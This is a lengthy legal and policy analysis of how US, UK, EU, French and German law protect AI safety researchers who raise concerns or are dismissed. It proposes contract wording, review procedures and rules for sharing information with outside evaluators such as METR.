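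Sometimes an employer discovers misconduct only after the dismissal. Christine McKennon, who sued the Nashville Banner newspaper for age discrimination, admitted during the case that she had copied confidential financial documents because she feared losing her job. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the copying did not defeat her claim, because the newspaper couldn't have dismissed her for something it didn't know about. But if an employer proves that it would have dismissed someone for the misconduct alone, a court will generally not order it to rehire them, and will award lost pay only up to the date it discovered the misconduct. The Supreme Court of California took a similar approach to discrimination claims in 2014.

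This gives companies a reason to search a former employee's files and messages once she sues. Safety staff are especially exposed if they kept copies of confidential documents to support their account.

### One dismissal under both tests

On 2 March a researcher in California tells a vice president that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company has skipped a test its safety plan requires. Section 1102.5 protects this report. On 9 March she discusses the test with METR on Signal, which company rules forbid. On 23 March the company dismisses her for "lack of integrity" and gives no details. When she sues, the company says it meant the Signal messages.

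Under McDonnell Douglas, she can easily complete the first step, because the company dismissed her only three weeks after the report. The company completes the second step by producing its rule and the messages. She must then prove that the company's stated reason, her use of Signal, was a pretext, and she can't deny having used it.

Under California's test, she should benefit from the 90-day presumption. Even if the company rebuts it, she needs to prove only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to show it was highly probable that she would have lost her job over Signal alone. The table shows how further evidence might affect the outcome under each test.

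| Further evidence | McDonnell Douglas | California's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company had dismissed three people for the same breach, none of whom had reported anything | Company probably wins | Company probably wins |
| It had only warned six such people | Researcher probably wins | Researcher probably wins |
| Nobody else had broken the rule, and the vice president asked for the inquiry the day after her report | Company probably wins, because the breach was a genuine reason | Researcher probably wins, because the company can't show what it would otherwise have done |
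| Nothing except the timing | Company probably wins | Uncertain |

The choice of test therefore matters most when there are no comparable cases, which is likely at a young company with new rules. The company could have strengthened its position by recording on 23 March which messages broke which rule. That record would not prove that the company would have dismissed anyone else for the same messages, but it would counter the suspicion that the company came up with Signal as a reason later.

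If the company had discovered the messages only on 1 April, they could not have been its reason for dismissing her. But if the company proved that it would have dismissed her because of them, and the court followed the McKennon approach, she could recover lost pay for only nine days. She would probably also lose any claim to shares due to vest after 1 April.

### Arbitration, cost and delay

An employee who has signed an arbitration agreement may never reach a jury. The arbitrator is supposed to apply the same statutory test. The Supreme Court of California held in 2000 that when employees arbitrate rights they can't waive, they must have adequate discovery, a written decision and all the remedies a court could award. The employer must also pay the costs unique to arbitration. Adequate discovery can still mean less than a court would allow, which would hurt an employee who needs years of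 disciplinary records to find comparable cases.

Arbitration also makes the result much more final. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision for legal error, whereas UBS had Murray's verdict overturned because of a few words in a jury instruction. An employee will probably keep any award she wins, but she will probably have no remedy if she loses because the arbitrator misread section 1102.6.

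Murray's case shows how long a lawsuit can last. UBS dismissed him in 2012, and he won at trial in 2017 (Claims Journal, 2022). Eight years after that trial, he had been to the Supreme Court twice and still had no enforceable award (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). His case is extreme, and most claims settle long before trial. But Lawson also waited years after losing his job in 2017, because the courts did not decide which test applied to him until January 2022.

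Legal costs can exceed the award. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the second reversal spared UBS the $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills. California courts can order an employer to pay a successful whistleblower's legal fees, but an employee who loses gets nothing towards hers.

Legal fees change the expected value of a lawsuit for the hypothetical researcher with a 20% chance of winning $1 million, who could instead accept $100,000 in severance and give up her claim. If she pays $300,000 in fees and recovers them only by winning, her lawsuit is worth minus $40,000 on average (a $200,000 expected award less $240,000 in expected fees). If a lawyer takes 40% of any award and nothing if she loses, it is worth $120,000 on average, only slightly more than the severance, which she could have within weeks. She could also complain to the Labor Commissioner, who investigates retaliation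 for free, though she would give up some control over the case.

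## Protection in the United Kingdom and the European Union

A dismissed researcher in Britain has two possible claims. If she has worked for the company long enough, she can challenge her dismissal as unfair, whether or not she criticised anything. If the company dismissed her for making a protected disclosure, she can bring a claim no matter how long she has worked there. The European Union sets minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers but leaves ordinary dismissals mostly to its member states.

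### What a British worker can report

Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a disclosure qualifies for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, environmental damage, danger to anyone's health or safety, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The problem can have already happened, be happening now or be likely to happen, and it can be outside the UK.

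Safety staff benefit most from the category of danger to health or safety, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a rule. A researcher in London whose tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon could report this without predicting more than 50 casualties, which California's SB 53 would require. The word "likely" might still cause her trouble, because an appeal tribunal held in 2003 that it means more probable than not. Her employer could argue that an attack with a 5% chance of happening isn't likely. She could reply that the law only requires that people be endangered, and that a 5% risk of an attack already endangers them.

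To be protected, a worker has to disclose information, not just an opinion. Solicitors Journal's *Southam v Berkshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust* describes a 2026 appeal in which the judge cited the need for sufficient factual content. A description of what a model did in a test would probably qualify, but "This release is reckless" probably would not. Korbak's argument that METR needed more access to OpenAI might not have qualified either, unless he had backed it with facts about a danger.

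The Act also protects many contractors and agency staff. An evaluator employed by METR would probably not count as the developer's worker.

### Employer, regulator or public

The conditions become stricter the further the information travels.

| Whom she tells | Extra conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Her employer | None |
| A regulator on an official list | She reasonably believes that the matter is within its remit and that what she says is substantially true |
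| Anyone else, such as a journalist | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't seeking personal gain and acts reasonably. She must also have told her employer or a listed regulator already, or reasonably fear retaliation for doing so, or (if no regulator covers the matter) expect her employer to hide the evidence |
| Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious | She reasonably believes it is substantially true, isn't seeking personal gain and acts reasonably, particularly in her choice of whom to tell |

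The case of Peter Jackson, a former detective, shows how demanding the second row can be. He claimed to have made 19 protected disclosures to the police complaints body. According to Solicitors Journal's *Jackson v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police*, the tribunal sat for 102 days and rejected all 19, partly because he had no reasonable belief that some central allegations were true. He lost his appeal in 2026. A safety researcher who reports a test result accurately but exaggerates what it means could have a similar problem.

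Britain has no single AI regulator, so she would also have to find a listed body whose remit covers her concern. The Health and Safety Executive deals with dangers to the public from people's work, which might include a dangerous model, but it has little experience judging one. The last row of the table may suit a biological weapon risk better. Even so, *43J*, a guide from the whistleblowing charity Protect, warns that protection is generally much harder to get for disclosures to people such as journalists.

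A less noticed provision could help staff who work with outside evaluators. If an employer authorises a procedure for making disclosures to someone else, a worker who follows it is treated as having told the employer. A researcher who warned METR through an authorised procedure might therefore not have to meet any extra conditions. The company would probably reply that the procedure was for sharing test results, not raising concerns, and the outcome could depend on the company's written instructions.

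Section 43J of the Act voids any term in an agreement between worker and employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This includes settlement agreements, so a company can pay an employee to drop her claim but not to keep quiet about a danger. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore can't prevent a disclosure that meets the conditions above. The ban can still apply to other criticism, such as calling the company's products mediocre, and a former employee has to judge for herself whether a particular remark is protected. A further ban on confidentiality terms is due in 2027, but Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that it covers only harassment and discrimination and doesn't apply to existing agreements.

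### Proving the reason for a dismissal

A dismissal is automatically unfair if a protected disclosure was the only or main reason for it, and compensation is uncapped. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases* explains that the tribunal decides whether a disclosure was protected, so an employer can't defend itself by saying it sincerely believed otherwise. Croydon's hospital trust dismissed a doctor, Kevin Beatt, for gross misconduct after an investigation had called his warnings about patient safety "entirely without merit", according to Thompsons' *Objective disclosure*. A tribunal found that the trust had really dismissed him for the warnings.

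The "main reason" test is harder for employees to meet than California's, which requires only that the report contributed to the dismissal. Campaigners who intervened in a recent Supreme Court case pointed out in *Interveners Case Rice v Wicked Vision Ltd* that an employee loses if her employer had another, equally dominant reason. A researcher would lose this claim in London if a vice president wanted her gone partly because of her warning and at least as much because she had used Signal.

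Until December 2026 employees could avoid this test by suing the manager who arranged the dismissal for subjecting them to a "detriment". They had to show only that the disclosure had more than trivially influenced the manager, and the employer was liable too. BCLP's *Whistleblowing* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously ended this option for employees on 2 December. Contractors who count as workers but not employees can still bring such claims, so a contractor on a safety team now has an easier test to meet than an employee on the same team. The court did not accept that contractors were better off overall, since only employees can seek reinstatement or interim relief.

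Employees can still sue over what happened before the dismissal. Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court Restores Order In A Landmark Whistleblowing Decision* (2026) gives suspension and a flawed investigation as examples. If a company searched a researcher's phone partly because she had reported a danger, she might be able to sue both the company and the manager who ordered the search. In California she could sue only the company. The National Law Review's *California Court of Appeal Finds Managers Not Liable for Whistleblower Retaliation* describes a September 2026 ruling that supervisors aren't personally liable under section 1102.5.

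Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal depends on the employee's length of service. The Court of Appeal held in 2008 that an employee who could bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim needs only some evidence that her disclosure was the reason. The employer must then prove its own reason, and if it can't, the tribunal may but need not conclude that the employee is right. An employee with too little service for an ordinary claim has to prove the reason herself. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) reports that regulations have confirmed a cut in the required service to six months for January 2027. The cut should also help recently hired whistleblowers, who could always claim but had to prove the reason themselves.

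### Breakdown of trust as a ground

In an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, the employer has to prove its reason, but neither side has the burden of proof on whether the employer acted reasonably. If the reason is misconduct, tribunals ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for believing it and had investigated properly. The employer doesn't have to prove that the misconduct happened.

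An employer that can't pass this test may instead cite a breakdown of trust as "some other substantial reason" for dismissal. In a 2012 case involving Ofcom, the communications regulator, the Court of Appeal warned that loss of trust is not a convenient label for any situation in which an employer feels let down. Tribunals accept this reason when a working relationship has collapsed, but they ask why it collapsed and what the employer did about it.

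Olivier Argence-Lafon, a senior insurance underwriter, won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim although his whistleblowing claims failed. According to Solicitors Journal's *Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate*, he had accused two managers of complicity in fraud. The company put him on a performance plan and then dismissed him, citing his performance and a breakdown of trust caused partly by the accusations. The tribunal found that some of his disclosures were protected, but that he came to hold unreasonable beliefs and raised them partly to derail a performance review. It still found the dismissal unfair because the company had not warned him before his disciplinary hearing that loss of trust would be a ground for dismissal, and had not checked whether his disputed performance targets were appropriate. The Court of Appeal restored that finding in 2026.

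The case gives employees only limited help, because the court accepted that the company's internal appeal might have made up for the lack of warning about trust. The appeal couldn't make up for the failure to investigate his targets. An employer that cites a vague ground in the first meeting and explains it properly on appeal may therefore win.

An ordinary unfair dismissal claim is the best protection Britain offers for dissent that isn't whistleblowing. A researcher dismissed after only arguing that a release was premature can make her employer prove its reason and defend its procedure. Its weakness has been the cap on compensation, which ends on the day the service requirement falls to six months. After that, she could seek the full value of her lost pay, although the tribunal can award less if she contributed to her dismissal or if a fair procedure would have led to the same result. BCLP's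 *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) describes a drafting quirk that may give someone dismissed in the last days of December the new six-month right but leave them subject to the old cap.

It is hard to say how often employees win. The UK government counted 646 awards for unfair dismissal in 2023/24, but that figure leaves out claims that settled, failed or ended without an award, and doesn't show how many awards went to whistleblowers. Claimants also face a growing backlog, with 68,192 cases open at tribunals in England and Wales in January 2026, almost 50% more than a year earlier, according to BCLP's *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2026).

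### Interim relief

An employee who says she was dismissed for whistleblowing can ask the tribunal to keep her contract going until the full hearing. If the employer won't take her back, the tribunal orders it to continue her pay and benefits. The statutory provisions on *Interim relief* also cover "any other benefit derived from the employment", which might include the vesting of shares. For the hypothetical researcher, who earns 100 shares a month at $500 each, that would be $50,000 a month. The provisions don't require her to repay anything if she later loses.

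Few people obtain interim relief. The Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026) explains that the employee needs a "pretty good chance" of winning, which means closer to certainty than to mere probability. Across Great Britain, tribunals used to receive perhaps 20 applications a year. Most offices now receive about that many each month, often with signs that the applicant used AI to write them, and most applications still fail. If the employer has an apparently good reason for the dismissal that is unrelated to the disclosure, the employee will usually need clear evidence that it wasn't the real one.

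She also has only seven days after her employment ends to apply, and the tribunal can't extend the deadline. A vague ground for dismissal helps the employer most at this stage. An employee with enough service can demand written reasons, but the employer has fourteen days to answer. If it told her only that it had lost trust in her, she may have to apply before she knows what she is accused of.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

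The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, data protection and financial services. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns such a breach, but their motives don't matter. The directive doesn't apply in the UK, which left the EU before member states had to put it into law.

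Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. Employees may skip this channel and report directly to a public authority. They may also go public if the authority fails to act in time, if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation or be unlikely to work. A private conversation with METR fits none of these routes, unless the company has appointed METR to receive reports on its behalf.

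The directive bans every form of retaliation, including dismissal, bad reviews and blacklisting. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Unlike California's presumption, this one has no 90-day limit. An employer that can offer only "lack of integrity" as its reason will struggle to rebut it. Employees can't sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement, and a company can't sue them over trade secrets if they reasonably believed they had to reveal the secrets to expose the breach.

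### Reporting a breach of the AI Act

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act. This protection applies automatically from 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, began enforcing the Act with national authorities on the same day.

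The AI Office had already opened an encrypted online tool for whistleblowers. They can write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains. The office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit, and reports on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. It can be hard to tell which authority should handle a case. The office's exclusive remit includes most systems built by the company that made the underlying model, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. National authorities handle many of the others.

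Developers of the most capable models have a general duty under the Act to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, without adequate safeguards, could well breach that duty, so the requirement of a breach is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

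EU whistleblower protection still has gaps. The AI Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a researcher worried about a model that her company uses only internally may have no breach to report. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products don't apply until August 2028, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*. An engineer who finds today that nobody properly oversees an exam-marking system therefore can't yet report that as a breach of the Act's oversight duty. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the directive won't stop her American employer from dismissing her, because it works through member states' laws.

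### London, Paris, Berlin and San Francisco

Member states can go further than the directive. French law, for example, protects people who report a threat to the public interest in good faith, even if nobody has broken a rule. Germany's statute is narrower and generally requires a breach of a listed law.

Both countries also restrict ordinary dismissals. A French employer must state a real and serious reason in the dismissal letter, and the country's highest civil court has held since 1990 that loss of trust is not such a reason in itself, though the facts behind it may be. In Germany, employees with more than six months' service in all but the smallest businesses can make the employer justify a dismissal. German courts allow dismissal on suspicion of serious misconduct if the suspicion itself has destroyed trust, but the suspicion must rest on objective facts, and the employer must first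 hear the employee's side. If the workplace has a works council, which represents the staff, the employer must also give the council its reasons beforehand or the dismissal is void.

The table shows how the researcher discussed earlier would fare in each city in March 2027 with 18 months' service. She was dismissed for "lack of integrity" after she warned a vice president about a biological weapon risk and talked to METR on Signal.

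| | London | Paris | Berlin | San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the company leave the ground unexplained? | No, if she brings a claim | No, the letter must give reasons | No, if she brings a claim | Yes, unless a law protects what she did |
| Does her warning count if no rule was broken? | Yes, as a danger to health or safety | Yes, as a threat to the public interest | Probably not | Only if she is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic |
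| What link between warning and dismissal is needed? | The warning was the main reason | The employer must prove an unrelated justification | The employer must prove an unrelated justification | The warning contributed, and the employer can't show it would have dismissed her anyway |
| Has she a claim if she had only disagreed with the release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

In the three European cities, the company would eventually have to produce the Signal messages, and might then win. Giving a vague ground for dismissal delays this, and may lead an employee to settle without knowing how strong her case is. In San Francisco, the same vague ground can be enough to end the dispute if no law protected what she said.

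The consequences for an employer that loses a dismissal case also vary by country. A French court can award an employee with 18 months' service no more than two months' pay for an ordinary unfair dismissal, a very small sum for a frontier developer. If it finds that the company dismissed her for whistleblowing, it can reinstate her or award at least six months' pay, with no upper limit. German courts usually declare that the employment never ended, which puts the employee in a strong position to negotiate a payment. Britain may become the most expensive of the three for an employer that dismisses a highly paid critic and can't explain why.

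A dismissed employee may have to pursue a separate dispute over her vested shares. American developers often grant shares to European staff under the parent company's plan, which has its own definition of cause and is governed by American law. A London tribunal could find her dismissal unfair while the parent company still maintained that she had lost her shares under the plan. German courts have begun to limit terms that cancel vested awards. In 2025 the Federal Labour Court held that a company could not cancel an employee's vested virtual options, which pay cash based on the value of the company's shares, just because he had resigned.

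## Contract wording and procedures that limit misuse

A company that wants its safety staff to speak up can narrow the grounds on which it may dismiss them. Take an illustrative clause, which doesn't come from any company's contract:

> The company may dismiss an employee for conduct inconsistent with the company's integrity or standards.

Under this clause, the company could dismiss any of four people for lacking integrity, but it has a good reason to dismiss only the first. The first is an engineer who sells a design document to a rival. The second is a researcher who accidentally mentions a design detail on an approved call with METR. The third is an employee who tells a launch meeting that the release is reckless. The fourth is a researcher whom managers suspect of leaking to a journalist, although their only evidence is that the two are friends.

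### Redrafting the clause in stages

A drafter can start by replacing "integrity or standards" with a closed list of serious acts, such as theft, fraud, harassment, covert recording and disclosing confidential information to unauthorised people. A closed list has no phrase like "including but not limited to". Criticising a release in a meeting isn't on the list, so the company can't use the clause against someone who does it. Drafters will forget something, so the company needs a way to add acts to the list. Each addition should apply only to what people do after they hear about it. Smaller breaches, such as using an unapproved messaging app, can count if the employee repeats them after a written warning.

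The researcher on the METR call is still at risk, because she did disclose confidential information. The contract can protect her by treating an act as grounds for dismissal only if the employee knew it was forbidden, or if it caused material harm or made such harm likely. She didn't mean to reveal anything, and little harm will follow if METR keeps the detail to itself. A test of intent alone would protect an engineer who carelessly published a model's weights, while a test of harm alone would protect a thief whom security staff caught in time. The words "made such harm likely" favour the company, because without them someone who left weights on an open server for a day could keep her job if nobody found them.

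An employee suspected of leaking should be judged by an objective test rather than by her managers' opinion. The redrafted clause requires evidence from which a reasonable person would conclude that she leaked, so a friendship with a journalist isn't enough.

A stricter clause would require the company to prove that the employee actually committed the misconduct. In 1998 the Supreme Court of California chose a looser standard for employers that had impliedly promised to dismiss people only for good cause. Jurors in such cases ask whether the employer reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith after an appropriate investigation. A contract meant to give employees more protection than this should therefore say so. As a compromise, a contract could let the company dismiss someone on a reasonable conclusion but require proof before it takes her vested shares, since the company may have to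 cut off her access to its secrets before it is certain but can wait to take the shares.

Of the four, the company can now dismiss only the engineer. The remaining changes deal with mistakes and hidden motives. The company gives the employee a written statement of what she did, when, which item on the list applies and what the evidence is. It may not later switch to another ground that it already knew about when it wrote the statement. These rules stop it from announcing a breach of trust and deciding afterwards what the breach was. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say they never received such a document. If the statement has to mention secrets, the company can ask the employee to show it only to her lawyer and the authorities.

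Notice gives an employee time to answer before the company decides whether to dismiss her. If she is accused of an unauthorized disclosure, for example, she may have an email in which a manager approved it. Waiting for her answer delays the decision by a few days, but a company that sees the email only after dismissing her has to reverse the dismissal or defend a mistake.

The last change is an express exception for dissent and good-faith safety reports. Leaving criticism off the list of grounds for dismissal isn't enough, because a manager can punish a critic without dismissing her. He may also find that her warning to a regulator contained confidential information, which is on the list. The exception has to override her other agreements too, or the company could still use a non-disparagement clause against her. But it should not excuse separate misconduct, such as stealing a model's weights,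 even if the same person sincerely warned the board about that model.

| | Original clause | Redrafted clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounds | The company may dismiss an employee for conduct inconsistent with the company's integrity or standards. | The company may dismiss an employee for misconduct only for: (a) theft, fraud or violence; (b) harassment or unlawful discrimination; (c) covert recording; (d) disclosing confidential information to someone not permitted to receive it; (e) using company systems or data without permission; or (f) repeating a breach of a written security or safety rule after a written warning. |
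| Intent or harm | No provision | An act counts only if the employee knew it was forbidden, or if it caused material harm or made such harm likely. |
| Test | No provision | The company must have evidence from which a reasonable person would conclude that the employee committed the act. |
| Particulars | No provision | The company must first give the employee a written account of the act, its date, the ground that applies and the evidence. It may not later rely on another ground that it knew of at the time. |
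| Answer | No provision | The employee has ten working days to answer, with an adviser if they wish. The company must respond to their main points in writing before it decides. |
| Dissent and safety reports | No provision | The company may not dismiss or penalise anyone for disagreeing with it, internally or in public, without revealing confidential information. Nor may it do so for a good-faith report of a safety concern, even a mistaken one, to a manager, the board, a public authority or an approved evaluator under the company's rules. This paragraph overrides other agreements and continues after the employee leaves. It does not excuse separate misconduct. |

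### Who reviews the decision

Words such as "material" and "reasonable" still require judgement, so it matters who applies them. If a researcher has tried to stop a manager's launch, neither that manager nor anyone who reports to him should decide whether she committed misconduct. Security and human resources teams normally answer to the same executives, so the reviewer could instead be an independent director, or a retired judge whom the independent directors appoint for a fixed term. An outside law firm is a weaker choice if it hopes for more work from the executives.

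The reviewer should be able to see how the company treated other people who did the same thing. A reviewer could have those records within a week, while an employee who sues may wait years for them. If six people used the same forbidden app, and the company warned five but wants to dismiss the sixth, who had criticised a launch, the reviewer could stop the dismissal. If there are no comparable cases, the reviewer can at least ask who requested the investigation, and when.

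A board committee should also have to approve any dismissal of safety staff, so that an executive must explain to the directors why the company is losing someone whose job is to find faults in its products. This would take little of the directors' time, since a company with 200 safety staff that dismissed 3% of them a year would send the committee six cases. The rule should cover redundancies and dismissals for poor performance, because a manager could otherwise avoid it by giving a different reason for the dismissal.

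Directors usually depend on executives for information, so they should receive the employee's written answer directly, along with any safety concerns she has raised recently. Even then, a board loyal to the chief executive may approve whatever he proposes. Outsiders could check on the board if the company published how many safety staff it dismissed each year, how many stayed, and how many in each group had raised concerns. The numbers for a single year would be too small to prove much.

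### Shares, proof and arbitration

The simplest financial safeguard is for the company to give up the power to take vested shares, except perhaps after a court has found theft or fraud. For the hypothetical researcher whose plan forfeits vested shares, who faces a 5-point added risk of dismissal and has a 20% chance of recovering $1 million in court, this change would cut the expected cost of speaking up from $110,000 to $65,000. Doubling her chance of winning in court would cut it only to $100,000.

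A company that wants to keep the power to cancel or buy back vested shares can let an independent trustee hold an employee's shares until any dispute over them is resolved. If she had 1,800 vested shares worth $900,000, the trustee would hold them all, and the company could not cancel them or buy them back during the dispute. She should be able to sell through the trustee whenever other staff can sell, with the trustee holding the proceeds until the dispute ends. Otherwise she could lose money if the share price fell, even if she won.

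Unvested shares are harder to deal with. The trustee could also set aside the 100 shares that would have vested each month and release them to her only if she wins. A year-long dispute would add 1,200 shares, worth $600,000. The company would want to settle quickly, but she would have a reason to delay, because with a 20% chance of winning, each extra month is worth $10,000 to her on average. The plan could limit her incentive to delay by capping the set-aside at twelve months' shares and requiring her to bring her claim within 90 days.

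A contract could also change the burden of proof by applying the two-stage test from California's general whistleblower statute to ordinary dissent and authorised conversations with evaluators, both of which whistleblower law mostly leaves out.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove that OpenAI retaliated against the executive it dismissed after she opposed "adult mode". OpenAI denies retaliating. A contract term could have required her to show only that her objections contributed to her dismissal, and could have resolved any remaining doubt against OpenAI, which holds the records. An arbitrator would normally apply a test both sides had agreed to, but a judge might hesitate to give a jury a standard of proof set by contract.

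Finally, the company can let employees choose between court and arbitration once a dispute has begun. Sayidali and colleagues count a ban on compulsory arbitration clauses among the best practices in whistleblower law, because companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view. Google stopped requiring its staff to arbitrate in 2019, after a mass walkout over its handling of sexual harassment. A company can ask the judge to seal documents that contain trade secrets. Some employees will still choose arbitration, for example to keep an accusation of misconduct off the public record.

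### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Even with a better dismissal clause, a researcher may not know which conversations the company allows. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report reprinted by Hindustan Times, that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account of their fears is second-hand, but he also called for clear rules, and even OpenAI's supporters could agree with that.

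Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators see the information instead and publish their conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

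Anthropic's staff can therefore assume they may share anything outside the named categories. If they could share only what somebody had approved, every unexpected question in a meeting would put them at risk, and cautious employees would say nothing. Named exclusions also make the company responsible for its omissions, since it can hardly blame an employee for sharing something it forgot to list.

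But "model architecture" is a broad category. If a new model does more of its reasoning internally, that is a design secret, and it may also be why people can no longer monitor the model well. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators described this overlap in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company should therefore add examples to its list. For instance, the list might say that staff can tell METR how much harder a model has become to monitor, but not which design change caused this. Staff also need a named person who will answer questions within a working day.

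Staff may also be able to share more with some evaluators than with others. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. A researcher who can speak freely to METR may have to be more careful with SecureBio, so staff need to know each evaluator's tier.

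Limits on what evaluators can publish reduce the harm when an employee accidentally tells them something confidential. Anthropic can't veto the findings of the evaluator METR, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI's terms for another evaluator, Apollo Research, are stricter. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both companies can therefore catch many accidental disclosures before they become public, and have less reason to dismiss the person responsible. But an OpenAI employee who tells Apollo about a problem can't be sure the public will hear of it, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to the information.

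METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. If managers are not present, they cannot hold an employee's opinions against her, but they also cannot check whether she revealed a secret. Companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals. Reuters reports that the safeguards under discussion include having a developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect secrets without discouraging staff from talking, but an observer in the room would defeat the purpose of a private interview.

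METR also has its own security measures. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automated security alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. These measures can help keep out hackers, but an evaluator would still know what an employee had told him.

A short rule could cover most of these points:

> Employees may share information relevant to the risks of the company's systems with approved evaluators, except information in the listed categories. An employee who is unsure may ask the evaluation contact and rely on the answer. Sharing listed information by mistake is not misconduct if the employee reports the mistake within two working days of noticing it.

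The last sentence gives people a reason to admit a slip while the evaluator can still delete the material. The company could still move someone who repeatedly makes mistakes to other work. The company should also name the approved messaging apps and say how long staff must keep their messages, so that they know whether they may use disappearing messages on Signal.

### The four "Right to Warn" principles

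*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) set out four principles for companies to adopt. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the letter. The table paraphrases the principles and compares them with the redrafted clause and the share safeguards.

| The company will... | Does the redraft meet this? |
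| --- | --- |
| Not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by hindering vested economic benefits | Yes, if it also gives up the power to take vested shares from critics |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | No |
| Support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or such an organisation, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Mostly, though only approved evaluators count as independent organisations for confidential reports |
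| Not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No |

The redraft protects people who give their names, so a company would need a separate channel to meet the anonymity principle. California already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but an independent organisation would also need to receive reports.

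The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because a published secret can't be recovered. The letter's signers accept that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use any adequate anonymous process that exists. A company could partly adopt the principle by protecting someone who reports a danger internally and to a regulator, gets no answer for 60 days, and then publishes the result of a test but not the method. British and EU law already protect some public disclosures after other routes have failed, so a developer with staff in London or Paris has to accept something similar.

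OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. That is far from accepting any of the four principles.

### Objections from employers

A company that suspects an employee of leaking its secrets can suspend her access within minutes and keep paying her during the review, so security staff's concern about leaks doesn't require dismissing her before the review ends. If she has ten working days to answer and the reviewer has another twenty, the process takes six weeks. At a salary of $390,000, that costs the company $45,000, plus at least one month's vesting, worth $50,000 for the hypothetical researcher. She could still reveal what she remembers, but dismissal wouldn't prevent that either, and while suspended she has a reason not to, because she could still lose her job.

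The greater danger is that a company will suspend a critic to silence her in the weeks before a launch. The reviewer should therefore have to approve the suspension within a few days, and a colleague should take over any safety concern the suspended employee was pursuing.

Employers also worry that someone who expects to be dismissed will file a safety report to protect herself. The redraft doesn't protect her from the consequences of separate misconduct, and a report she knows to be false isn't in good faith. But if the company has to meet the demanding "clear and convincing" standard, even a weak report could make her hard to dismiss. A fair adjustment would lower the standard to "more likely than not" when the company had opened its investigation before she reported anything. The company should have to register each investigation with the reviewer and give its reasons, so that managers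 don't open one into every critic just in case.

Copying California's 90-day presumption into the contract would make this problem worse, because it would always cover a researcher who raises concerns every week.

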